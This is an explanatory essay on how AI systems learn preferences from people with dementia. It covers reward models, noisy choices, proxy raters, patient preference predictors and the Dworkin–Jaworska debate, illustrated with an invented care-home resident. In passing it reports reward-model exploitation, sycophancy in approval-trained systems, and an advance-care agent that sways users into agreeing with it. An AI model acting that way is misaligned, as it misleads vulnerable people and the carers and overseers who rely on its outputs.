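# Learning from the preferences of cognitively impaired or dependent people in care settings

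## How AI systems learn preferences, and what care settings change

Preference learning is a family of methods for adjusting an AI system to what people say or show they like. Developers use it to train chatbots, recommendation software and some assistive robots, and they usually assume that raters understand the task and can stop when they want to. In care settings, however, the user may have dementia, may tire within minutes, or may need the machine and the staff around it to get through the day. These conditions make it much harder to tell what a smile or a rating means, and whose wishes the system should follow when a person's current reactions conflict with what she used to want.

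Ruth, an invented care home resident, is 84 and has moderate dementia. A companion robot on her table chats with her, plays music and reminds her to drink. Its software detects whether she smiles, answers, turns away or pushes the robot aside, and the robot does more of whatever came before a smile. After some weeks it mostly sings old pop songs in a bright, childish voice, because Ruth smiles at them. Her daughter remembers her as a music teacher who left the room when anyone put pop on. After each session, a care assistant enters a star rating on Ruth's behalf because she cannot use the screen.

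Most of the parts of such a robot already exist. *From Long-Term HRI to Dementia Care* (Valentine, Šabanović and colleagues, 2026) reviews how robots personalise their behaviour for older people. One robot, MARIO, played music tied to each user's own memories at sites in Ireland, Italy and the UK. In a six-month pilot, another team adjusted a robot's personality and the difficulty of its tasks from session to session for users with dementia. Ruth's robot is somewhat more advanced than these, since the reviewers found no published system that keeps adapting as a user declines.

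### From reactions to a reward model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an influential version of the method, which trained simulated robots and game-playing programs without giving them a written goal. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair, taking three to five seconds on average. The researchers used these choices to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour by predicting how people would rate it. The program then practised by trial and error to raise its score. Contractors compared clips of the new behaviour, and the process repeated. Each experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

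*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how developers train chatbots. They first fine-tune a model on good answers that people have written. Then they ask people to compare pairs of the model's own answers, which is easier than writing an ideal one, and fit a reward model to the comparisons. Finally, they train the chatbot to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. They add the penalty because the reward model is only an estimate, and a chatbot trained too hard to raise its score will exploit the reward model's errors.

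AI systems can learn from feedback other than comparisons. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) treat demonstrations, comparisons and presses of a stop button all as choices from a set of options, so one formula covers them. Under this approach, Ruth's smile counts as choosing this song over others the robot might have played, and pushing the robot aside counts as pressing the stop button.

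The formula is the Bradley-Terry rule. Let uA be what option A is worth to a person and uB what option B is worth. The chance that she picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(uA − uB)))

The number b measures how consistent her choices are. At b = 0 she picks at random, and as b grows she gets closer to always picking the option she values more. Suppose Ruth prefers Schubert to a pop song by one unit. She picks Schubert 88% of the time if b = 2 but only 62% of the time if b = 0.5, even though her preference is equally strong in both cases.

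Two limits follow from the algebra. Only the difference uA − uB enters the rule, so comparisons alone reveal only relative worth, as Liu and colleagues point out. Ruth's answers can be the same whether she enjoys both songs or both make her miserable. The difference is also multiplied by b, so a 62% preference could come from a difference of one unit and unsteady choices (b = 0.5) or from a difference of a quarter of a unit and steady choices (b = 2). Software that assumes b = 2 will estimate that Ruth has only a weak preference between the songs, even if the true difference is a full unit.

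The robot also has to ask more questions when a person's choices are less steady. If it offers Ruth the same pair five times and goes with the majority, it finds her real preference about 99% of the time at b = 2 but only about 72% of the time at b = 0.5. To get back to 99%, it would have to ask her roughly 75 times, which would be reasonable with a contractor but absurd with Ruth.

Developers rarely measure b. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that developers typically fix it at one value, as though all raters were equally reliable. Christiano and colleagues made a small allowance for error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Ghosal and colleagues found that guessing b too high does more damage than guessing it too low, and the rule shows why. When a person picks a song by mistake, a system that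 assumes b = 2 shifts its odds towards that song by a factor of about 7.4, compared with about 1.6 if it assumes b = 0.5. Ghosal and colleagues propose calibrating b by giving people a known goal and measuring how well their choices serve it. This is awkward for Ruth, because she would have to keep in mind a goal that is not her own.

The evidence only partly supports having software assume a low b for anyone with dementia. In *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions*, Enkavi, Weber and colleagues (2017) asked people to choose between pairs of candy bars and counted circular choices (A over B, B over C, yet C over A). The rate was 2.8% in healthy people and 6.1% in patients with epilepsy and damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory that Alzheimer's disease damages early. Guessing would give 25%, so the patients' choices were noisier than normal but far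 from random. In a small study of investment choices, *Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia patients do not succumb to the Allais paradox*, people with Alzheimer's disease picked the option with the higher expected gain 75% of the time and healthy controls 79%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports that damage to the frontal lobes can make preferences more variable from one choice to the next while each choice still follows an orderly ranking.

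Setting b is therefore more than a technical decision, because whoever sets it decides how much say Ruth has in what the robot does. A low value guards against reading too much into a slip, but at b = 0 nothing Ruth does can change the robot's behaviour.

### What the method takes for granted

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists the premises that reinforcement learning from human feedback inherited from economics and control engineering, including that human preferences exist and that all of them can be measured. A care home makes four simpler assumptions harder to rely on: that the rater understands the options, will want the same thing tomorrow, can say no without repercussions, and is the one who lives with the result. The last holds only loosely even in ordinary chatbot training, where paid annotators stand in for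 the users.

Impairment undermines understanding first. To compare two songs, Ruth must remember the first until the second ends, and a conversation is far harder to remember than a two-second clip. Studies of assistive robots often avoid this problem by choosing participants with little cognitive impairment. Participants in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study with people with paralysis, had an average cognitive score of 33.9 out of 35. Understanding also depends on how the options are presented. *Investigating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence Powered Interfaces* (Maddali, Dixon and colleagues, 2022) analysed interviews with 17 people with mild to moderate dementia. One said that pictures would help enormously when words lost their meaning, while another preferred written directions because simplified pictures might all look the same. If Ruth picks at random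 between two icons, the icons may be unclear.

Impairment also makes it harder to assume that a person will want the same thing tomorrow. Everyone's preferences drift, as Lambert and colleagues observe, but dementia changes memory, speech and habits over months, at a pace that is hard to predict. Valentine and colleagues suggest that snapshots of one user may in effect show different people. However, Kliem, Forster and Leder (2022), in *Aesthetic Preference for Negatively-Valenced Artworks Remains Stable in Pathological Aging*, found stable preferences for emotionally negative artworks in 15 people with Alzheimer's disease.

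Fatigue makes answers less reliable within a single day. Even people without dementia pay less attention when they label data for long. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators sorted texts by sentiment, and the average run of identical labels rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the late batches. The trend was clear in two of the three annotators. This makes the arithmetic above worse, because the extra questions needed to compensate for noisy answers also make the answers noisier.

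Tiredness can also push answers in one direction, and averaging more of them does not remove that bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this argument about paid annotators under stress. They offer it as a hypothesis that still needs testing, but if preferences do depend on the rater's state, the reward model learns an average over whatever states the data contain. Say that Ruth chooses Schubert four times out of five in the morning and the pop songs four times out of five when she is worn out in the late afternoon. If three-quarters of the robot's sessions fall in the afternoon, it will learn that she chooses pop 65% of the time. That figure is wrong for both times of day, and a different timetable would have changed it.

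Dependence can limit Ruth's ability to refuse. Christiano and colleagues let their contractors mark two clips as impossible to compare and left those pairs out of the data, but Ruth has no equivalent option. If she pushes the robot away, she may sit alone until supper, and if she complains, it is to the people who wash and feed her. Her acceptance is therefore weaker evidence of her preferences than the same acceptance from someone with alternatives. This is more an inference from her situation than a measured effect, though Valentine and colleagues do count undue influence and over-reliance among the risks of personalised robots in dementia care. They also expect robots to take more initiative as users decline, so a robot's influence would grow as the user became less able to resist it. A system trained on approval may also become sycophantic, flattering the user at the expense of accuracy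 or the user's own good.

Other people can also change what the device does. In the interviews that Maddali and colleagues analysed, one man said his wife had set their voice assistant, without his knowledge, to tell him to eat at noon. He said he would not have had lunch otherwise. Several participants wanted an AI to check with them before it simplified a screen or called for help. They were regular users of technology with an average age of 62, so their views probably only partly represent Ruth's.

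A proxy rater is a relative or care worker who answers on someone's behalf, like the assistant with the star ratings, so the rater is not the person who lives with the result. The assistant may give five stars because Ruth was content, or because Ruth was quiet and the shift was short of staff. Professionals often rely on families to say what a person with dementia would want and assume that the answer is accurate, according to *Advance Care Planning in Dementia*. A reward model fitted to such ratings predicts what the assistant or the daughter approves of. Whether it also predicts what Ruth wants depends on how well they know her and how closely their interests match hers.

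### Severity and decision-making capacity

Dementia is a general term for conditions, such as Alzheimer's disease and vascular dementia, that impair memory, language, judgment and eventually the ability to look after oneself. The decline usually takes years and is uneven. A person's ability can change with the time of day, the surroundings or her mood.

Clinicians grade dementia severity mainly on two scales, the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) and the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR). The MMSE is common in ordinary clinics and the CDR in specialist research, according to Brogaard, Hahn‐Pedersen and colleagues (2025) in *Mapping between the Mini‐Mental State Examination and the Clinical Dementia Rating scale*. The MMSE is a short, 30-point test of orientation, attention, calculation, recall, language and spatial skill. For the CDR, as *The iADRS as an integrated measure of cognition and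 function* describes, a clinician interviews the patient and, separately, someone who knows the patient well, then rates six areas of life from 0 to 3. These ratings produce a global score and add up to the "sum of boxes", which runs from 0 to 18.

The studies use different MMSE bands. The higher cut-offs in the table come from *Investigating the Impact of ABCB1 3435C>T (rs1045642) Variant on Severity*, a genetic study of Egyptian patients, and the lower ones come from *Assessing Microstructural and Molecular Brain Changes in Early Cognitive Decline*, a brain-imaging study.

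| Stage | MMSE, higher cut-offs | MMSE, lower cut-offs | CDR global score | CDR sum of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27–30 | 24–30 | 0 | 0 |
| Very mild | no separate band | no separate band | 0.5 | 0.5–4.0 |
| Mild | 21–26 | 19–23 | 1 | 4.5–9.0 |
| Moderate | 10–20 | 10–18 | 2 | 9.5–15.5 |
| Severe | 0–9 | 0–9 | 3 | 16.0–18.0 |

Someone who scores 20 on the MMSE has moderate dementia by one convention and mild dementia by the other. Ruth, with an MMSE score of 14 and a CDR of 2, has moderate dementia by any of these standards.

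What she can decide depends on her decision-making capacity, which neither scale establishes. Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. In England and Wales, under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity "in relation to a matter" if, because of an impairment of the mind or brain, she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. A person who can retain the information only briefly may still have capacity, as may one who understands it only when it is explained in simple language or pictures. According to the government's notes to the Act, a person may lack capacity for one matter and have it for another, and the loss may be partial, temporary or fluctuating.

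Ruth may well be able to choose between two songs at eleven in the morning. She is much less likely to be able to decide whether a company may store years of recordings that chart her decline, because she can hardly picture the consequences she would have to weigh. A test score is at best a rough guide to what she can decide. *Euthanasia in Dementia*, a review of Dutch and Belgian practice, cites an analysis of 32 studies in which people with an MMSE below 16 tended to be unable to understand and appreciate alternatives, while those above 24 generally kept their capacity. Ruth scores below 16, but the same analysis found that even people with severe Alzheimer's disease can often still express a choice and give some reasoning for it.

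Practice is cruder than the law. In *Assessing Older Adults’ Decision-Making Capacity for Independent Living*, health workers described colleagues who treat capacity as something a person either has or lacks. *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention* notes that doctors frequently disagree about the capacity of people in the early and middle stages of dementia. A robot with a single setting for "has capacity" would treat capacity in the same all-or-nothing way.

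The wishes of a person who lacks capacity can still have legal force. In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court ruled on whether people who lack capacity can consent to confinement by expressing their wishes and feelings. Hall (2026), in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*, traces the question to a proposed change in Northern Ireland's code of practice. According to a summary by 39 Essex Chambers (2026), the court decided that someone who cannot make decisions about her residence and care can still give subjective consent to arrangements that would otherwise deprive her of liberty.

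### Three views of whose preference should count

When Ruth lacks capacity for a decision, a surrogate (someone with authority to decide for her) may have to make it. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the surrogate must act in her best interests and consider her past and present wishes and feelings, along with the beliefs and values that would have influenced her. The Act does not rank these considerations, and they conflict in the case of the singing robot.

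On one view, Ruth's earlier preferences have authority. The robot should do what she would have chosen with her capacity intact, a standard lawyers call substituted judgment, so it should play Schubert or nothing. A second view gives authority to her present preferences, so the robot should play the pop songs, which she visibly enjoys. A third view considers her welfare independently of her past and present preferences. The robot should keep playing the songs if they leave her calmer, better rested and more willing to eat, and stop if they keep her from sleep or from other people. This standard is narrower than the legal idea of best interests, which includes her wishes.

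The disagreement is partly moral, and no experiment can settle that part, but each view also depends on facts. Following the earlier Ruth's preferences is workable only if her daughter or a written record can show fairly accurately what she would have wanted, and it is most attractive if the illness has hidden her old tastes rather than replaced them. Following the present Ruth's preferences requires that her smiles and refusals reflect them consistently, even when she is confused or tired, and that the robot did not create those preferences itself. The welfare view requires a measure of how she is doing that does not implicitly rely on her approval or the staff's opinion. It also matters how often the three views would require the robot to act differently, because nobody has to choose between them when they agree.

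## The case for following what the person would have chosen

If Ruth's earlier preferences have authority, her daughter has to work out what Ruth would say about the singing robot if she could still think the matter through. This is a factual question, and answering it doesn't require her to decide whether pop songs are good for her mother or whether she can stand to hear them on visits. A well-known test, cited in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022), is to ask what the patient would decide if she "miraculously were to awaken for a few moments".

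Surrogates normally turn to substituted judgment only when the patient has left no usable advance directive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* defines an advance directive as instructions a person leaves while she still has capacity. *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (Technical University of Munich, 2025) describes how these decisions are made. If a directive covers the situation, doctors follow it. If there is none, relatives or legal representatives try to establish what the patient would have wanted, and if they cannot do that in an emergency, doctors act in her best interests. This sequence varies between legal systems. In England and Wales, a valid advance refusal of treatment is binding, but there is no separate step for substituted judgment.

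The awakening test doesn't settle how far the lucid person would take her dementia into account, which matters a good deal. If Ruth woke for five minutes, she might answer as the music teacher her daughter remembers. Or she might consider that she is about to slip back into dementia, that the afternoons are long and that the songs cheer her up, and tell her daughter to leave the robot alone. Substituted judgment is about what she would choose for her actual circumstances, so the lucid Ruth would have to know what her afternoons are like, but her daughter remembers what Ruth chose when she was well.

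### Dworkin's argument and the case of Margo

The best-known philosophical defence of the earlier self is in *Life's Dominion* (1993), by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. He starts by distinguishing experiential interests from critical interests. People have an experiential interest in whatever they enjoy, such as good food, a warm bath or a game of cards, and it lasts only as long as the enjoyment does. Their critical interests lie in what they think makes a life good, such as being close to their children or doing worthwhile work. People can be mistaken about their critical interests and can regret having neglected them. These interests also matter to people for reasons other than how they feel, which is why someone may want her children to flourish after her death.

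Margo was a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik, a medical student, described in a medical journal. She read mystery novels from a different place each day, painted the same picture over and over, and struck Firlik as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks us to suppose that years earlier, while she still had capacity, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she might catch once she had Alzheimer's, and that she now catches one that doctors could easily cure.

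Dworkin thinks that respect for Margo's autonomy favours following the document. He argues that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions, which explains why we let competent people make choices that are plainly bad for them. If we instead respected people's choices because they usually know what is good for them, the document would be weak evidence, since Margo signed it before she had any idea what her life with dementia would be like. Autonomy in Dworkin's sense requires the ability to act from fairly stable convictions, which Margo has lost. Following the document therefore overrides no autonomous decision of the present Margo, and the last decision she made with that ability still stands. Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy.

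Dworkin argues that concern for Margo's good is also a reason to follow her earlier wishes. Her critical interests are about her life as a whole, and she still has them though she can no longer think about them. If she believed that years of contented dementia would spoil the life she had made, he thinks prolonging those years harms her, however pleasant they are. He concedes that a community might be unable to bring itself to let a happy woman die of a curable illness. He thinks that would be a reason to override her autonomy, and that we should not pretend to be respecting it.

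The argument depends on whether an interest can outlast a person's ability to care about it. Agnieszka Jaworska replies that many people with dementia can still value things, and Rebecca Dresser replies that the present patient's welfare should come first. Even if we accept Dworkin's position, it covers little of what a companion robot does all day, because it gives the earlier self authority over critical interests and most of the robot's activity concerns experiential ones. Ruth's dislike of pop could involve either kind. If she simply found it boring, that should no more decide what she hears now than an old distaste for olives should decide what she eats. But if she spent forty years teaching children that music deserves attention, a robot that sings to her in a baby voice may be an affront to a value she built her life around.

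Written instructions seldom settle such questions, because someone has to interpret them. Barzun (2023), in *Alzheimer's, Advance Directives, and Interpretive Authority*, defends a general policy of enforcing directives but allows the proxy more freedom where a directive is vague. The proxy may then reassess the patient's life as a whole, including what the patient's character since the onset of dementia adds to it or takes away. Margo's present character could therefore influence a judgment that her earlier self was supposed to make.

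### Predicting from people like her

Most people leave no advance directive, and the relatives who decide for them correctly predict their choices in hypothetical treatment scenarios at best about 68% of the time. Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a patient preference predictor, software that estimates which treatment an incapacitated patient would have chosen. Its builders would survey a large number of competent people about which treatments they would accept in various conditions, record characteristics such as age, sex and religion, and train a statistical model to predict the answers from those characteristics. Doctors would then enter an unconscious patient's characteristics and get an estimate of how likely someone like her was to want the treatment. Howard and colleagues report that a preliminary version was as accurate as surrogates, even though it left out age and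 other traits known to matter.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) presents the first working model to use machine learning. The researchers used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a large European survey of older people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One version of the model used only demographic data, another added information that a hospital would probably have on file, and a personalised version also drew on people's values and preferences. The researchers fitted each version to four-fifths of the sample and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating the process until they had tested it on every fifth. The best version was right 70.6% of the time. All three did better than the participants' partners, who were right about 58% of the time according to Code & Cure's *When Algorithms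 Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast by an AI researcher and an emergency physician.

The best model's 70.6% accuracy should be compared with that of a guess made without knowing anything about the individual. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) reports that 65.2% of 1,469 respondents to the Swiss part of the same survey wanted to be resuscitated. A doctor who assumed that everyone did would therefore be right about 65 times in 100, compared with about 71 for the model. The two samples are not identical, so the gap of five or six points is approximate, but it is far smaller than the gap between the model and the partners. The partners were less accurate than the blanket assumption, partly because some of them answered that they did not know.

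The podcast's hosts also report that age, sex and similar facts predicted people's answers better than their values or medical history did. This strengthens critics' old objection to these tools, that a decision based on what other women of 84 want does not respect Ruth, even if it is what she wanted, because nothing in it came from her. A model can be "personalised" in that it has a lot of data about someone, and still base its predictions mostly on the group she belongs to.

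Meier and colleagues found a more awkward problem in the survey answers. In Switzerland, fewer than 8% of 70-year-olds who receive resuscitation outside a hospital live to be discharged. Only 9.3% of respondents picked the correct range, up to 25%, and those who did were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation. The question also offered no alternative, such as comfort care, so some people may have thought they were choosing between resuscitation and abandonment. A model that predicted every answer perfectly would reproduce these misunderstandings, and many of the people it predicted would accept resuscitation might have refused if someone had told them the odds.

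### A model of one person

Earp, Wendler, Rid and others answered the objection about group data by proposing a personalised predictor, usually called the P4. Developers would take a large language model, which has learned general patterns from a huge body of text, and train it further on one person's emails, messages, medical records, questionnaires and, if she agreed, social media posts. This extra training, known as fine-tuning, shifts the model's output towards what that person tends to write. Relatives could then ask the model about a treatment decision. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) calls the P4 a "digital psychological twin" and reports that its proposers have not yet finished or formally tested a detailed prototype.

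Earp and colleagues rely partly on a study in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and had language models answer a long social survey as those people would. The models matched the participants' answers about 85% as well as the participants reproduced them two weeks later. Earp and colleagues compare this figure favourably with human surrogates, but if people repeat 80% of their answers, the models match 68% of them, which is about what the better surrogates manage on treatment choices.

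Results from tests closer to medicine are mixed. In Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 predicted choices between hypothetical treatments with about 70% accuracy. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers per person to 64% with ten, then levelled off. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a transplant, but this barely improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples reached 82% accuracy, so the examples evidently held enough information about the person, but the language models failed to use it. Newer models may do better, though a model's general ability is poor evidence that it can identify what is distinctive about one patient.

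### What agreement with an AI proxy measures

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement rate in this literature, for a prototype called ACPAgent. Fifteen people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, described which daily activities and goals of care mattered to them and how much pain or expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last few weeks of life with relatives quarrelling at the bedside. In each scenario, they recorded whether they wanted resuscitation before reading the agent's recommendation and its reasons. They agreed with the recommendation in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%).

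That figure includes nine cases (12%) in which the agent recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen and the person then agreed with it. The agent matched people's own first choices in 56 cases (75%). A rule that gave everyone the group's most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53.

The record of individual decisions also suggests that the agent relied mainly on each person's previous answer. The software fed each round's responses into the prompt for the next. From the second scenario on, the agent recommended what the person had chosen in the previous scenario in 57 of 60 cases. People changed their answer between scenarios 17 times, and the agent anticipated two of those changes. It did well with participants who gave the same answer throughout but badly when new circumstances changed what someone wanted, and a surrogate mainly needs help when circumstances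 are new.

To measure a prediction's accuracy, researchers need to record the person's answer before she sees the prediction. Agreement is measured afterwards, so a persuasive system can raise it by changing the person's mind, and a fluent explanation may be enough to do that. One participant said the agent gave her words for what she was feeling, and another complained that it was too agreeable. In Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, Kenny Choo, who led the project, warns against treating the 86.7% agreement rate as a measure of success. It could reflect acquiescence (a tendency to agree whatever the question), too much trust in a machine, or an agreeable model. He adds that a person may adopt the agent's position along with its wording, and then cannot easily tell which of her values were hers to begin with.

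In advance care planning, an agent's influence on a person's choices need not be bad. A competent person who reads the agent's reasons and changes her mind has made a new decision, which she can later reverse. But if the agent is used to represent her wishes once she has dementia, her relatives will have no way to tell which of her convictions came from using it.

### Why results from competent people may not carry over

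All of these tests used people who could say what they wanted, because researchers need an answer to check the prediction against. Earp and colleagues accept that nobody can check a prediction directly for the patients the tools are meant for. There may be no record of what the patient thought, she cannot confirm it now, and if doctors withhold treatment and she dies, she never will. Even a patient who recovers may have been changed by the illness. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* describes a researcher who is building such models from the records of Harborview, an American hospital. He can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and can later say whether it was right. People with advanced dementia do not recover, so this check would exclude them.

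Earp and colleagues respond that incapacity makes every method hard to test, including asking relatives, so the fair course is to compare methods on the best test available. They have a point about substituted judgment, because that standard concerns what the competent person would have said, and researchers can ask competent people. But the questions researchers have asked are a weakness. The Swiss survey, for example, had a question about a sudden cardiac arrest, which a healthy person of 70 can more or less picture. It is much harder to picture being four years into dementia, content most days, unable to follow a conversation, and ill with pneumonia. A method that accurately predicts answers about cardiac arrest could be inaccurate about a case like this.

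People with dementia also lose capacity over years, rather than suddenly as in a car crash. Their last clear statement of what they wanted may be old, and they may have changed their mind after the diagnosis without telling anyone. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity and comparing what they say with predictions based on earlier data. That design would suit dementia well, since many people are diagnosed while they can still discuss what is coming.

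People also disagree about what counts as a correct prediction. A patient with a needle phobia might refuse an injection that she needs and, on reflection, wants. Earp and colleagues hold that the software should then follow her deeper values rather than the refusal she would actually have given. This is ethically reasonable, but it weakens the argument from accuracy, because the surveys record people's choices and no comparable record exists of their deeper values. If a prediction differs from what the person would have said, existing tests would count it as an error even if it correctly reflected those values.

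### Unhelpful or unnecessary

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that better accuracy would not make the personalised predictor worth using. If the patient's records contain evidence of what she would want, relatives and doctors should read that evidence themselves. Otherwise, the model relies on patterns from its general training, which makes it a population-based predictor that looks personal and may even write in the patient's style.

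She illustrates this with Alice, an invented patient whom a car crash has left unconscious, with brain damage and certain paralysis if she lives. Suppose that a month earlier, in a long exchange of messages, Alice told a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than such a life. The model may get the answer right, but her family would learn more from the message itself, because they could see whom she was writing to, how recently and how seriously. If Alice never wrote about anything of the kind, the model will still answer in the same confident tone. More realistically, the evidence would be mixed. Alice's church taught that withdrawing life support was a sin, and she repeated this to her family for years, but she had recently confided doubts to a friend while hiding them at home. A model that learns from frequency will probably give the answer she repeated for years.

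Marchegiani proposes a retriever instead. It would search the patient's records for passages that bear on the decision and quote them, for and against, with the date and source. The relatives and doctors would weigh the passages. She acknowledges that this exposes more private material than a prediction does, including what other people wrote to the patient, and suggests that someone bound by confidentiality could look through the results first.

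Earp and colleagues finished their reply to critics before her article appeared, but several of their points are relevant to it. They compare the software with current practice, in which relatives rely on patchy memories of old conversations and some patients have nobody. They expect a model to infer a person's underlying preferences from many sources and apply them to situations that person never discussed. They also suggest that it could produce reasons for relatives to examine, such as a 1990 email in which a man said he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke.

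Their point about inference reveals a gap in the dilemma, because most evidence about a person falls somewhere between decisive and absent. What Alice wrote about her garden, her mother's last illness or her impatience with hospitals doesn't settle the question, but someone who knew her well would draw on all of it and interpret it using a general knowledge of people. Marchegiani counts evidence as individual only if it directly expresses the patient's beliefs or values, and much of what a good surrogate relies on would fail that test too.

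Her argument is stronger when checked, though. She points out that there is currently no reliable way to trace a fine-tuned model's output to a particular document, so a reason in that output could be a paraphrase of a real email or an invention. The 1990 email helps the family only if they can open it, and a retriever would have found it. She also notes that the interview study put each transcript directly into the model's prompt instead of fine-tuning, and she doubts that this would work for years of someone's messages. Her own retriever would avoid that problem by choosing which passages to include. A system that first retrieved and displayed the passages, then drew a tentative conclusion from them, would keep most of what both sides want.

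Some critics object to prediction of any kind. Funer and Hempeler, in *From Inferring Preferences to Enabling Choice*, argue that a deliberate statement of will respects autonomy better than even a highly accurate prediction, and they want developers to put more effort into helping people write directives. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of campaigns for directives have had limited success, and that a recent review found no evidence that advance care planning influences decisions at the end of life. Ballantyne and Style suggest that software could draft a directive while the person still has capacity, for her to correct and approve. Earp and colleagues welcome this suggestion, which would narrow the disagreement because the decision that counted later would be hers. However, nine people came to agree with ACPAgent after using it, which is a reason to record what she thinks before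 she sees the draft.

### Using the same predictions for best interests

Not all surrogates accept the software's aim of following what the patient would have chosen. Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one would support using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. The other five would not, because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient rather than on what she would have chosen. Many interviewees also thought that the surrogate, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. Some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care.

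Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, see a use for preference predictors even when a decision is based on the patient's best interests. For the sake of argument, they accept a very strong form of the objection that group data are too impersonal for substituted judgment. That objection doesn't apply to best-interests decisions, because they aren't presented as the patient's own. Doctors in intensive care make many such decisions, and Weissglass and colleagues suggest that predictions could make them faster, more accurate and more consistent. They also see this as a relatively uncontroversial setting for testing how well the tools work.

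The proposal fits an unconscious patient with no family better than it fits Ruth. If nothing else is known about someone, what similar people want is a reasonable first guess at what would be good for her. But staff know much more about Ruth, because they can see whether she eats, sleeps and enjoys company. The predictions would also come from competent people imagining dementia, and how well they imagine it is already in doubt. A predictor used this way may count healthy people's fears a second time, as evidence of what is good for the patient.

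### Meals, bathing and company

Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) report in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that no hospital has adopted a preference predictor in the 18 years since the idea first appeared. They blame the design of the predictors, which developers have treated as elaborate copies of advance directives. Advance directives give a few broad treatment preferences regardless of the setting, the time available or the people involved. This omission is especially serious in care homes. A model that predicts with 70% accuracy whether a resident would want resuscitation doesn't help staff work out whether she would rather bathe in the evening.

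The case for prediction is weaker for daily choices, even though a personalised model could in principle cover them, since emails and shopping records contain more about food than about ventilators. Substituted judgment exists because an unconscious patient cannot be asked and the decision cannot wait. Ruth can push a plate away, and a wrong choice of supper can be corrected the next day. Earp and colleagues themselves say that surrogates should find out what an incapacitated patient wants now, as far as she can express it, both as a clue to her earlier preferences and because it may deserve weight in its own right.

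Earlier preferences still matter in daily care when they reflect something like a critical interest. Suppose a resident was a vegetarian for fifty years because she thought killing animals was wrong, and she now reaches for her neighbour's sausages. If she had merely disliked meat, the staff should go by what she wants now. Since she had a conviction, Dworkin's argument gives them a reason not to serve her sausages, and they can easily act on it if she is just as happy with something else. Bathing can raise the same issue for a woman whose faith or sense of modesty ruled out being undressed by a man. She may no longer object, but that does not show that the rule never mattered to her.

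Wishes about company are harder to predict, because old habits reveal little about the reasons for them. Someone who ate alone for decades may have prized solitude, or may have been shy or busy. A model trained on her diary and messages would learn that she turned down invitations and would probably predict that she wants to be left alone. A retriever might find the letter in which she explained why. For Ruth, it would be useful to find her own explanation of whether she could not bear the pop songs themselves or having them played at her when she had not asked.

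## The case for following what the person chooses now

The main rival to Dworkin's view holds that Ruth's present concerns should guide her care, even where they differ from what she used to want. Old letters can show what she cared about at 60, but she may still care about things at 84, and the people around her can find out what they are by asking and watching her.

### Valuing without a life plan

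The most influential defence of this view is the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska's *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She accepts most of Dworkin's reasoning but rejects a premise in each of his two arguments. One is that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests, and the other is that they have lost the capacity for autonomy. Jaworska replies that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, and that this is enough for them to form critical interests and have the capacity for autonomy.

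Valuing something differs from merely wanting it. A person who craves a biscuit wouldn't mind losing the craving, but if she values honesty, she thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and her self-respect depends partly on whether she lives up to it. She doesn't need a view of her life as a whole to value something in this way, so a person who has lost track of her own past may still be proud of being useful or ashamed of having been rude.

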